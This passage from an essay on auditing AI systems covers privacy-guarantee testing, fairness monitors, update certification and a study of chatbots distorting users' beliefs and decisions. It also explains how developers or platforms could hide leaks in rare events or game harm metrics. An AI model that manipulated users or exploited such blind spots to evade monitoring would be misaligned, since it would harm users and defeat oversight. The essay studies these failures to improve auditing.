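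### Checking a promised limit from outside

A company can claim that its system is differentially private with ε = 1, but outsiders may be unable to see the code. In *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, Gilbert and McMillan (2018) asked how well outsiders could check such a claim by choosing databases, feeding them to the system and studying the outputs. They found that attackers can efficiently break any privacy guarantee that outsiders can efficiently verify.

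Suppose a test needs r outputs from each database and, at least two-thirds of the time, correctly accepts systems that meet the privacy guarantee and rejects those that miss it by a set margin. A system that misses it by that margin does so on some pair of neighbouring databases, D and D′. Suppose an attacker has r outputs from one of the two and wants to know which. The attacker uses a description of the system to generate r more outputs from D, then gives both batches to the test as if they came from two neighbouring databases. If the first batch also came from D, the two batches look perfectly private and the test will probably accept. If it came from D′, the test will probably reject. So the same r outputs are enough for the attacker to identify the database.

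The theorem concerns systems that fail to meet their privacy guarantee, and doesn't mean that an attacker can break a system that meets it. When leaks accumulate, exploiting a faulty system may take a million outputs, in which case no general test can reliably catch every such fault with fewer. An auditor may be able to run only 10,000 queries, while the users of a popular service may collect a million answers in a day.

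Any fixed number of tests can miss a privacy leak that is rare enough. Suppose a system prints a certain error code once in a billion runs if Bea is in the data and once in a trillion if she isn't. Anyone who sees the code has strong evidence that she is in the data, because the code is a thousand times more likely if she is. But an auditor who runs the system a million times will almost certainly miss it, and a larger test could miss a code that was rarer still. Gilbert and McMillan use this idea to prove that no finite number of queries can verify pure differential privacy, the version without δ.

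Allowing a small δ makes verification possible, because the definition then tolerates events that are rare enough. But an auditor who wants precision of about δ needs a number of queries that grows at least as fast as 1/δ². Gilbert and McMillan give 10⁻⁸ as a typical δ, which implies around 10¹⁶ queries for each database. At 1,000 queries a second, that takes more than 300,000 years.

*On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues, 2022) proves a broader limit. Without assumptions about the system, no procedure that sees only outputs can estimate ε with guaranteed accuracy, however modest the accuracy and confidence required, and none can be guaranteed to disprove a false claim about ε. Estimation becomes possible if the output probabilities change smoothly, as they do with Laplace noise. In the paper's experiments on a version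 of that noise, the estimator needed only about 1/400 of the samples the theory required. But a company could lie about the smoothness as well as about ε. If the estimate conflicts with the company's claims, at least one claim is false, but if it agrees with them, the company may still have fooled the estimator.

Auditors can still catch many ordinary mistakes. Ding and colleagues built a program that searches for two neighbouring databases and a set of outputs whose probabilities differ by more than the promised factor. It found counterexamples for several published but incorrect algorithms within seconds. Anyone can rerun a counterexample, so it works much like a certificate, except that the final step is a statistical test with a chosen false alarm rate. Ding and colleagues say their tool isn't meant for dishonest developers, who could hide a violation in an event too rare for the tool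 to detect.

### What access to the code changes

With access to the code, an auditor can answer some of these statistical questions exactly. Cebere and colleagues run a program on one database and record every random choice and every noisy result. They then run it on a neighbouring database with the same random choices, and force each noise-adding step to return the result it gave in the first run. Everything outside those steps should be identical in both runs. If the program takes a different path, private data has influenced a part of it that should be independent of the data.

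The replay also shows how much the input to each noise-adding step has changed. In the paper's demonstration, a program counts the records, doubles the count and adds noise suitable for a number that one person can change by 1. Adding one record changes the doubled count by 2, so the noise is half what it should be. A black-box auditor might need thousands of runs to detect this error, but the replay reveals it in two runs.

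The method found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries. One library removed extreme values from the data but then mistakenly calculated its result from the original data. Another ran two noisy procedures on the same column and recorded the privacy loss from only one, so the true ε was twice the reported figure. A third left a logarithm out of its advanced composition formula. For 100 answers at ε = 0.1 and δ of one in a million, this error raises the 5.3 calculated above to about 1,400. The software therefore always fell back on a more cautious rule, which wasted privacy budget but didn't put anyone's privacy at risk.

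The record of the two runs is locally checkable evidence, because anyone with the code and the recorded random choices can repeat the runs and see the fault. This supports the view that instrumentation can close the gap, but the instrumentation has to record what happens inside the program, because a log of the system's answers wouldn't have contained the evidence.

A clean result is weaker because it covers only the databases and program paths the auditor tried. The method assumes that any mistakes by developers are honest and that they give the auditor control over the program's randomness. The auditor also needs to know that the company runs the same code in its service. Cryptographic proofs can help confirm this, though Cebere and colleagues note that such proofs show only that the program follows its description, not that following the description protects privacy.

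### Language models that each hold a piece

Language models raise a different problem because they seldom output noisy counts. In the study by Patil and colleagues, several agents gave exact answers from separate tables, and those answers together revealed John's worry about his heart. The researchers built 119 scenarios to test whether agents could block sensitive inferences without obstructing harmless ones, such as linking records to find redundant insurance claims.

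The first figure in each cell below is the share of sensitive inferences the agents blocked completely, and the second is the share of harmless tasks that succeeded.

| What the agents used | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
| A list of sensitive combinations and the past questions | 30% / 64% | 39% / 74% | 92% / 64% |
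| The list, past questions and an estimate of what the questioner knew | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| The list and a history shared by all agents, any of which could refuse | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

With step-by-step reasoning only, Qwen's agents let through 69% of the sensitive inferences and 69% of the harmless ones. Gemini's let through 66% of each. Neither model's agents could tell the two apart, as one would expect if an agent judges a question without knowing what the other agents have disclosed. GPT-5 did better with the same information, so a stronger model can sometimes infer a question's purpose from the question itself.

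Asking agents to estimate what the questioner already knew raised the blocking rate sharply but lowered Qwen's and Gemini's success on harmless tasks by 12 or 13 percentage points. Sharing the history avoided that drop. Even with the best combination of model and defence, agents completed the harmless task and blocked the sensitive inference in only 62% of paired cases.

The attacker had a ready-made plan, which made the tests hard on the defences, but the stronger defences had a list of sensitive combinations. Anyone writing such a list for a real company has to think of John's combination of purchases and missing diagnosis before an attacker does. The shared history also requires agents to show each other what they have been asked, which may be acceptable within one company but is difficult between a shop and an insurer.

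In *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Asif and Amiri (2026) study agents that work in a chain, each passing its output to the next. Each agent has its own secret, and its output reveals at most ε about that secret. This ε limits mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells you about another on average, unlike the worst-case ε of differential privacy. They prove that the final output of N agents reveals at most (2^N − 1)ε about all the secrets together, which is 31ε for five agents. The bound roughly doubles with each added agent, and they interpret this as a sign that leaks amplify along the chain.

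The paper's own assumptions give a much lower limit. The final output reveals at most ε about the last agent's secret, plus whatever it reveals about the earlier secrets once the last one is known. The last agent learned about the earlier secrets only through the output it received, so the second part can't exceed what that output revealed about them. Repeating the argument back along the chain gives a total of at most Nε, or 5ε for five agents. The leaks therefore add up, as in differential privacy, rather than doubling at each step.

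For one model tested on medical questions, the average amount each agent revealed about its own secret rose from 0.49 in chains of two agents to 1.05 in chains of five. This doesn't test the bound, which concerns the final output and takes each agent's own leak as given. Penalising leaks during training cut the averages to 0.06 and 0.14, but also reduced success on harmless questions by six percentage points in both cases. Both the theory and the experiments are reasons to set a limit for the whole chain, since five agents can each meet a limit of ε and still leak 5ε in total.

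### Whether a person can show that their data was used

Someone may want to prove that a company trained a model on their medical forum posts even though the model never repeats them. They could try membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a particular record was in its training data. Models often assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on, so an unusually high probability is evidence that the record was used.

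The strength of that evidence depends on the attack's error rates and on what share of the posts the company used. Suppose an attack flags 5% of the posts a company used and 0.1% of those it didn't. If the company used 1,000 out of 100,000 posts, the attack flags 50 of them and 99 unused posts, so a flagged post has only a one in three chance of having been used. If the company used half the posts, the chance is 98%. In both cases, the attack misses 95% of the used posts and can't distinguish them from unused ones.

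The false alarm rate is also hard to establish. A tester needs to know how the model would have treated the same post without having trained on it, but there is usually only one model. Comparing older posts with posts written after training ended can mislead, because the attack may detect new names and events instead of signs of training. Researchers can also train additional models to imitate the target, which Cebere and colleagues call computationally demanding and specific to each algorithm. Few outsiders could afford to do this for a large commercial model. Randomly chosen canaries solve the comparison problem, but only for people who planted them before the company collected the data.

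Strict differential privacy also makes it harder for people to prove that a company used their data. If a model has ε = 0.1 for each person, no attack with a 0.1% false alarm rate can detect more than about 0.11% of the people in the data. The limit that protects Bea from a curious employer also prevents her from showing that the company ignored her objection to its use of her posts. A publisher may still be able to prove that the company used its collection if the limit applies to each article separately. Privacy losses add up over records as well as answers, so the total ε for 1,000 articles can be 100, which is no limit in practice. An individual author still could not prove that the company used a single article.

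### Capping the total instead of detecting the leak

Supporters of privacy budgets can accept all these limits on detection because their method doesn't require detecting leaks. A company decides how much total privacy loss it will allow, and its software deducts the ε of each answer from that total. Ding and colleagues describe tools that track the remaining budget while a program runs and stop the program when none is left.

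The strongest argument for a budget is that nobody has to foresee the attack, which is a large advantage over a list of sensitive combinations. The limit holds whatever the questioner already knows and however they combine the answers, including with methods invented later. A budget attached to the data also covers people who work together, because it counts all their questions. A limit on each account's requests failed to do this when Ann's colleagues shared their results.

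A budget also gives defenders of certificates something to check, because anyone can confirm a breach by adding up the entries in the company's ledger and comparing the sum with the limit. Earlier attempts at checkable rules required a regulator to guess how many requests were safe. The composition rules replace that guess with a calculation, although somebody still has to choose the limit.

Capping the total privacy loss makes each answer less accurate. If a hospital wants to give 100 counts with a total ε of 1, the simple rule allows 0.01 for each count, which gives a typical error of about 100 patients. The advanced rule allows about 0.018 each, which reduces the error to about 54. Either error matters little in a count of 40,000 patients across a region but makes a count of 60 patients in one clinic useless. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy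 in AI agents, describes an alternative in which the analyst states how accurate the answer must be and the software keeps the privacy loss as small as it can. This guarantees a useful answer, but the total privacy loss depends on how many such answers people request.

Budgets work best for organisations like statistics offices, which can decide before a census how many tables they will publish. A company that runs a chatbot can't predict how many questions people will ask. Once it has used up the budget, it must stop answering from that data or allow itself more. If it allows itself a new ε of 1 each month, the total after five years is 60 by the simple rule, even though each month's record shows the company within its limit.

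The unit that the budget protects also matters. If the limit applies to each email and Bea appears in 30 emails, her total privacy loss can be 30 times the limit. Cebere and colleagues found that libraries were often unclear about which changes to a database their guarantees covered. A ledger is also reliable only if its entries are correct, and one library recorded a single privacy loss for two procedures.

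### When nobody holds the whole budget

A person's data is usually spread over many companies. Suppose 20 of them hold records about Bea, and each keeps to a total ε of 1. By the simple rule, her total is 20, which would allow an observer's odds to change by a factor of nearly 500 million. This is a ceiling, not an estimate of what anyone will learn. But each company's promise to Bea puts almost no limit on what they reveal together, and an inspector who checked all 20 ledgers separately would find no breach.

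A regulator could divide a total ε of 1 among the companies, which would leave each with 0.05. A company that published a single count would then need a typical error of about 20, and every new company would reduce the others' shares. A central ledger could divide the budget more efficiently, but its keeper would have to know which records at the bank, the hospital and the shop belong to Bea. That would require a register linking much of her life, itself a serious privacy risk. Companies that give exact answers fit neither scheme, because an exact answer, like every disclosure in John's case, has no finite ε.

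Even a perfect ledger wouldn't help keep information from reaching the wrong person. Suppose a shop's assistant should tell Bea her delivery address but not reveal it to Carl. Differential privacy limits how much an output can depend on Bea's data, whoever receives it. When Bea asks for her address, a useful reply depends on it completely, so a budget strict enough to protect the address from Carl would also keep it from Bea. The method suits statistics about groups and wasn't meant for services that look up one person's details.

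For this kind of harm, the relevant rule governs who may receive what information. Lahjouji and Colaco draw on contextual integrity, the theory that whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on the people involved and the norms of the setting. A clinic may properly send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist but not to an employer, even though the total amount disclosed could be the same.

Information-flow control turns such rules into software. It labels each piece of data, keeps the label attached when the data is combined with other data, and blocks the result from going anywhere the label forbids. Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that, of the mechanisms they survey, only this one covers both leaks from combining sources and inferences that build up over several sessions. If the labels are right, one log entry can prove a violation, for example by showing that a message labelled as containing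 Bea's address went to Carl.

Accurate labelling is harder when a language model combines the data. An assistant in a personnel department might read Bea's sick note and then draft 20 emails. The cautious rule labels all 20 as containing medical information, because any of them could. Staff would have to approve many harmless emails, and might soon approve them without reading them. If the software instead relies on the model to identify which emails used the note, the labels depend on its accuracy, and an email that hints at Bea's illness without naming it could go out unlabelled. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests an agent across databases, files, memory and messages under a single privacy policy, so there is little evidence yet of how often this would happen.

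## Whether slow distributional harms show up in the records

A privacy budget works because software can add up the privacy lost with each answer. Unequal treatment can't be measured this way, so a lender can't assign an amount of unfairness to each refusal and stop when the total reaches a limit. But decisions are easy to count, and an overseer with the records can track how often a system refuses each group from month to month.

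### Turning decisions into an interval

A fairness monitor is a program that reads decisions one at a time and, after each one, updates its estimate of the gap between two groups. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) analyzes what such a program can estimate, using coin tosses in place of decisions. The monitor can track the share of heads so far by storing one number and updating it after each toss, and the result is exactly right whatever produced the tosses. Estimating the long-run share of heads requires further assumptions, because after a million tails the monitor can't distinguish a coin that will always land tails from one that will land heads from then on.

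Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, assume that the system is a Markov chain. This means that the probability of each event depends only on the system's current state, and that these probabilities never change. To estimate a gap in refusal rates, their monitor pairs each decision about a woman with one about a man. It records 1 if the model refused only the woman, −1 if it refused only the man, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values estimates the gap. After t pairs, the margin of error is

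ε = √(σ² ln(2/δ) / 2t),

where δ is the accepted chance of error and σ is the distance between the largest and smallest possible values, here 2. For 95% confidence, the margin is about 2.7/√t. It is 12 percentage points after 500 pairs and 0.9 points after 100,000.

Reducing the margin to the half-point gap in the lending example takes about 295,000 pairs. That is far more than the 58,000 cases per group calculated earlier, mainly because the monitor's formula holds for any refusal rates, including those near 50%, where chance variation is greatest.

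This interval is valid at any one moment, but someone who checks it every day will eventually see one that misses the true gap. Henzinger and colleagues therefore give a wider interval, which has a 95% chance of never missing the true gap. By their formula, its margin after 100,000 pairs is 2.0 points instead of 0.9. Computing power is not an obstacle, since their monitors took between 13 and 54 microseconds to process each event.

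The assumption that probabilities never change is harder to accept, because a slow distributional harm is a change in those probabilities. Suppose the benefits office graded every answer, and its chatbot had a 4% error rate for both groups for a year before the rate for second-language writers rose to 7%. A monitor that averaged over the whole history would typically need about 12 weeks to distinguish the new gap from zero, because the average would include the year of equal treatment. A monitor that used only data from after the change would need about 15 days. A year after the change, the first monitor's estimate of the gap would be 1.5 points, half the real one.

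Nobody knows in advance when a monitor should restart, so it can restart on a fixed schedule. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, tested this with a related monitor that compares an old model with its replacement. When the data changed in sudden bursts, confidence intervals based on the whole history missed the true running average in 15.6% of streams, although the target was 5%. Restarting every 2,000 cases reduced the misses to 6.5% of windows. But shorter windows contain less evidence, and with 2,000 pairs the margin of error at the benefits office would be about six points, twice the gap.

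### What an outside watchdog can prove

These calculations also assume that the monitor sees everything that affects the next event, which an outside watchdog usually doesn't. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) considers a watchdog that sees each loan applicant's group and the bank's decision, but not the credit score. Successive observations may then depend on each other in ways the watchdog can't see. To calculate a valid interval, it needs an upper limit on the system's mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the system's starting point stops mattering. The margin of error grows with the square root of that limit.

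For their simulated bank, Henzinger and colleagues used a cautious limit of about 170,000 steps. With that limit, reducing the margin to 0.1 would take about 4 billion observations for one measure of the gap and about a trillion for the difference in approval rates. A bank that logged a million events a day would need 11 years for the first and more than 2,700 years for the second. After 700 million observations, the estimate had almost stopped moving and was probably good, but the interval still ran from −1 to 1, which was too wide to prove it.

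In a smaller example, the true mixing time was at most about seven steps. Using a cautious limit of 205 steps instead made the interval about five times wider. So an insider who understands how the system works can prove more from the same record than an outsider can.

### Decisions that change the people judged

A bank's decisions can also change the population it will judge later. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, built a monitor for a simulated bank whose loans affect credit scores. A borrower who repays gains a point, which raises the average score of a group of N people by 1/N, and a default lowers it by the same amount. The monitor keeps a running total of these changes to the average. It subtracts the total so far from each observed score, averages the results to estimate the group's initial average, and adds the latest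 total to estimate the current average.

In a simulation, one bank maximised its returns, while another also tried to give creditworthy applicants from two groups the same chance of a loan. The second bank applied its fairness rule at every step, yet the gap between the groups' average credit scores ended up wider than under the first bank. Henzinger and colleagues explain that equalising the chances can lead a bank to lend to more people in the disadvantaged group who can't repay, and that their defaults lower the group's scores further. An inspector who checked only whether the bank followed its rule would find nothing wrong.

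The monitor could follow the scores because it had a formula for how each repayment or default changes them. Nobody has a comparable formula for how a wrong answer about benefits affects someone's income a year later, or their willingness to ask again.

### Fair parts that make an unfair whole

*Individual Fairness under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) showed that components which are each fair can also combine into an unfair system. One of its settings is advertisers competing for the same space on a web page. Suppose an employer bids one dollar to show a job advertisement to any qualified person. A shop that sells household goods bids two dollars for new parents, who buy more of them, and fifty cents for everyone else. If the shop takes part in 60% of auctions, new parents see the job advertisement 40% of the time and other people see it every time. The employer's records show equal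 bids, and the shop has an ordinary commercial reason to bid more for new parents. Only the company that runs the auctions has records showing that new parents see the job advertisement less often.

Two tests that are each fair can also produce an unfair result when combined. Suppose an employer screens CVs with one tool and recorded interviews with another, and shortlists applicants who pass both. Each tool passes exactly half the men and half the women. Both tools pass the same men, so 50% of men pass both. Among women, the two results are unrelated, so only 25% pass both. Each supplier can prove that its tool passes men and women at the same rate, but men are twice as likely to be shortlisted. To detect this, an auditor needs to link each applicant's two results, or at least count the men and women on the shortlist.

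### Subgroups nobody has named

Even a complete record of final decisions can hide the mistreatment of a group if nobody checks that group's results separately. Suppose a lender approves every older man and every younger woman and refuses everyone else. If the four groups are equal in size, the approval rate is 50% for men, for women, for older people and for younger people, even though no older woman or younger man gets a loan. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) call this pattern fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*.

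An auditor can confirm the disparity with a simple count once someone suggests looking at older women. Finding the subgroup is much harder when the records contain many characteristics. With 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, a subgroup's definition can require a yes, require a no, or ignore each fact, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible subgroups. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding a mistreated subgroup is, in general, as hard as a learning problem with no known fast method, even when the subgroups have simple definitions. Leaking prompts are also easier to confirm than to find.

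Correcting for the number of tests is less of an obstacle than searching through the subgroups. If an auditor divided a 5% false-alarm rate among all 3.5 billion subgroups, a disparity would have to be nearly seven standard errors from zero to count as significant, instead of about two. Detecting the same disparity with 80% power would require only about seven times as many cases as a single planned test. The auditor could also search half of the records and test the worst few subgroups on the other half.

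Kearns and colleagues used ordinary machine-learning methods to guide the search. These methods can find subgroups that no auditor would have thought of, but some subgroups may still be treated unequally even if the search finds nothing. The search also can't find a group defined by something the company never recorded, such as whether an applicant was writing in a second language.

### Rejected by every firm

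Some harms fall on people who have nothing in common except that a model misjudges them. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is one in 10 billion. If all ten use the same model and it judges each person the same way every time, they all reject the same 10% of qualified applicants. Each employer's error rate is 10% in both cases, so no employer can tell from its own records whether the others are rejecting the same people.

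*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial models on 11 datasets of text, images and speech, and found that some people's data was misclassified by every available model. When a model improved over time, the improvement mostly helped people whom another model already classified correctly. An annual audit of that model would record progress, even though the people misclassified by every model rarely benefited.

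Buying from different suppliers may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that chose at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

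Models' errors can do serious damage even if they only partly overlap. Suppose the ten employers use ten different models, and half of each model's wrong rejections fall on the same people. About 5% of qualified applicants would then fail all ten screens. The models' agreement rate on test questions can't be converted directly into such a rejection rate, because employers set different requirements and people apply to different jobs. Measuring the real rate would require matching applicants across firms.

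### Ten updates that each lose half a point

Losses can also build up over time within one company. If a company accepts any update that lowers accuracy by up to half a percentage point, ten updates can lower it by five points even though each one passes its test. Statisticians call this bio-creep. Balachandran's protocol is partly a response to it, and provides a single guarantee against error for the whole chain of updates.

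The protocol runs the old and new models on the same cases. If they agree on a case, the update can't have changed the accuracy there, whatever the right answer is. Two versions that disagree on 0.4% of cases can therefore differ in accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. Once the monitor has compared enough cases to be confident of that disagreement rate, the company can certify that the update lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point without looking up any correct answers. If the versions disagree more often, staff check a random sample of the disagreements.

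Balachandran tested the protocol on 715 pairs of models, using a tolerance of one point. It raised an alarm for 98.6% of the runs in which an update had lost at least two points, and for none in which the update was harmless. More than half of the audits of acceptable updates needed no checked answers. When the models disagreed too often to skip checking, the protocol needed a median of 327 checked answers, compared with 2,906 if staff checked cases regardless of whether the models agreed.

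Balachandran keeps false verdicts from accumulating over the years by spreading a single error budget over the whole sequence of updates. If the budget is 5% and each update's share is inversely proportional to the square of its position in the sequence, the first update gets about 3%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%. The shares never add up to more than 5%, however many updates follow, so the company can be 95% confident that every verdict in the sequence is correct.

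But this guarantee doesn't cap the total loss. A verdict of "safe" means that an update loses less than its tolerance, so ten correct verdicts with a tolerance of half a point each still permit a loss of almost five points. Balachandran writes that the budget rules out bio-creep "in the family-wise sense", which means only that no update gets a safe verdict if it loses more than its tolerance. In the tests, the protocol certified some updates with small but real losses, as its definition of "safe" allows.

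A company could cap the total loss by halving the tolerance with each update, which keeps the sum of the tolerances below twice the first. But the number of answers staff must check grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so at the same disagreement rate, the tenth update would need roughly 260,000 times as many checks as the first. It would be more practical to compare every new version with the original model and set one limit on the total loss. New versions would disagree with the original more often over the years, so staff would have more answers to check. The company would also have to keep the original running, which it may not be able to do if it rents the model from a supplier.

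An average can also hide which group is losing accuracy, as at the benefits office. If a similar rise in errors were spread over three updates, each could lower accuracy by almost a full point for second-language writers but by just under half a point overall. Balachandran's protocol can test listed groups separately, and testing this group with a half-point tolerance could catch the loss. However, the theory mainly covers systems that choose among fixed answers, such as approve or refuse. It excludes free text that somebody has to judge, such as a benefits chatbot's replies.

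### What 1.5 million conversations revealed

Measuring an error rate requires answers that are right or wrong. A chatbot's influence on its users is harder to define. In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest attempt to measure it, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's records to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might ask a chatbot to write a public comment and submit a draft that doesn't express their view.

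The researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what someone really values. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each of three risks: distorting the user's beliefs, replacing their value judgments and taking over their decisions. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely, including emotional attachment to the chatbot and personal vulnerability. Software grouped similar cases and summarised them without showing the researchers individual users' messages.

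Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three severe risks, appearing in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of use.

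Some transcripts contained signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs or acted on them, and in 0.018% they had taken actions they seemed to regret. Some had sent messages Claude wrote for them and later told it things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because users may never tell the chatbot that they regret a message, and those who believe something false don't know they have anything to report.

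Even rare classifier mistakes matter when the measured rates are this low. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but those could include cases where it confused "moderate" with "severe". If it wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

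To look for a trend, they applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Risky subjects such as relationships took up a larger share of the conversations, but that can't explain the whole rise, because the rate also increased within those subjects.

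The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it unfolded over several months. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models could even produce such a trend without any change in their influence. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 500 are complaints about technical failures. If improvements halve the complaints, the risky share rises from 5% to 6.7%, although the number of risky conversations is the same. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the trend to any single cause, and say their data can't support blaming a particular model.

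Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three risks, and to conversations in which they had apparently come to believe something false. Approval was well below average only when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgment, and those signs often included regret. A company that relied on ratings to find harm would therefore miss many users who hadn't noticed the harm themselves.

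Training on such ratings could make the problem worse, so the researchers tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training. They gave it replies to 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering ones, so the model was neither pushing Claude towards such replies nor correcting them.

The study supports the view that records can reveal more than isolated violations. A few shocking transcripts would not have revealed these rates, and the comparison across subjects shows where to look first. But privacy restrictions limited the researchers to one conversation at a time. On their scale, an occasional question like "should I send this now?" counts as mild. Someone who asked it before every personal message for a year, each time in a new conversation, would leave hundreds of mild transcripts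 and perhaps no severe one.

Linking each user's conversations would expose that habit, but would give users somewhat less privacy. It wouldn't show whether the chatbot had made the person less confident, or whether the person was already anxious and found the chatbot convenient to ask for advice. To find out, researchers need to know how similar people fared without the chatbot, or with a different version of it.

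### Holdout groups and staged release

Random assignment provides this comparison. The benefits office could send a randomly chosen 5% of people to human advisers and the rest to its chatbot, then compare the share of each group that received the money they were entitled to. Apart from how they were advised, the two groups would differ only by chance, even in ways nobody had recorded, so a large enough difference in results would be evidence that the chatbot had caused it.

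A company can also release an update to a random 10% of users first and compare them with the rest before going further. Staged release is easier to accept than a permanent holdout because everyone eventually gets the update, but this also makes slow harms harder to detect. If the release takes six weeks, there is no comparison group after that, and an effect that takes two years to develop will look like a general trend.

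In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, which produced more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Participants assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended ones, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Because the assignment was random, it is reasonable to attribute these differences to the type of conversation.

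People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This finding is closer to what the public worries about, but it is weaker evidence of cause because participants chose how much time to spend beyond a daily minimum. Lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't measure the effect of using one. With about 327 people in each of the text and two voice groups, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. It could easily have missed a smaller effect that would still matter across a billion users.

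Experiments can also give the wrong answer when the treatment affects people who don't receive it. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and a random half of them get a chatbot that improves their applications. The users win 60 of the jobs and the others win 40, so the chatbot appears to raise the chance of getting a job from 8% to 12%. But if everyone had the chatbot, there would still be only 100 jobs, and everyone's chance would be 10%, the same as if no one had it.

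The error can also hide a harm. If a chatbot shifts its users' political opinions by four points and they pass on three points of the shift to friends in the holdout group, researchers will measure an effect of one point. They can reduce this problem by assigning whole towns instead of individuals, so that most friends are in the same group. They then need many more people, because residents of a town tend to resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.02 between residents' opinions, 20,000 people in 40 towns provide about as much information as 1,800 people assigned individually.

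Some effects are too widespread to measure by comparing places with and without chatbots. Sharma and colleagues connect their work to the theory of gradual disempowerment, which holds that people will lose influence over the economy and culture as AI systems take over more roles in both. A town without chatbots would still buy from companies that use AI and read news that AI helped to write. Researchers could compare countries that adopt AI at different speeds, but those countries differ in many other ways.

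### Better scores with the same harm

Measurement becomes harder still when a company knows which number a regulator will check. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a platform that must keep the average harm score of its recommendations below a limit. The same harmful post can appear with different wording, captions or thumbnails, and an automatic detector may score the versions differently. In the paper's invented catalogue, one post scored 0.85 in its original form and 0.10 in a reworded form that was just as harmful. With a limit of 0.10, the platform's most profitable choice was to recommend only the reworded post, which met the limit exactly even though every recommendation was harmful.

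Their repair is to give every version of a post the highest score that any version receives. Rewording then gains the platform nothing. At a limit of 0.10, the platform in the model stopped recommending harmful posts altogether, and at 0.20 they made up 7.4% of its recommendations. The repaired score also limits the true share of harmful recommendations, H:

H ≤ M/α + η.

Here M is the platform's average repaired score, α is the lowest repaired score of any harmful post, and η allows for labelling mistakes. If M is limited to 0.20, α = 0.85 and there are no mistakes, at most 23.5% of recommendations can be harmful, whatever the platform's strategy. Checking this aggregate result takes only simple arithmetic, provided the regulator has already decided which posts are harmful and which versions mean the same thing.

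That work has to be extremely accurate. If the regulator wrongly labels a single harmful version as harmless, the platform can devote all its recommendations to that version, so high average accuracy among labellers offers little protection. The detector also has to recognise at least one version of each harmful post. If it gives every version of one post a score of 0.05, then α is 0.05 and the formula's limit on harmful recommendations is 400%, which has no effect. Burnat and Davidson tested only synthetic catalogues, and their guarantee doesn't cover new versions the regulator hasn't listed.

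A company can also improve an average by changing which cases it includes. Suppose the benefits chatbot answers 200,000 questions a year from second-language writers and gets 7% of them wrong, which is 14,000 wrong answers. The office then adds a button that sends the chatbot simple questions about opening hours. If second-language writers use it 150,000 times and always get the right answer, their error rate falls to 4%, but they still receive 14,000 wrong answers about their benefits. Counting wrong answers or calculating separate error rates for each type of question would reveal this. But if the office knows the regulator will count wrong answers, it can lower the count by sending difficult questions to a telephone line, where nobody grades the replies.

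## Whether evidence can be pooled across companies

An office that suspects its chatbot of causing harm can search its own records. But when many companies each cause a small part of a harm, each may have too few records to detect it. A regulator who gathered all the records would create a new privacy risk.

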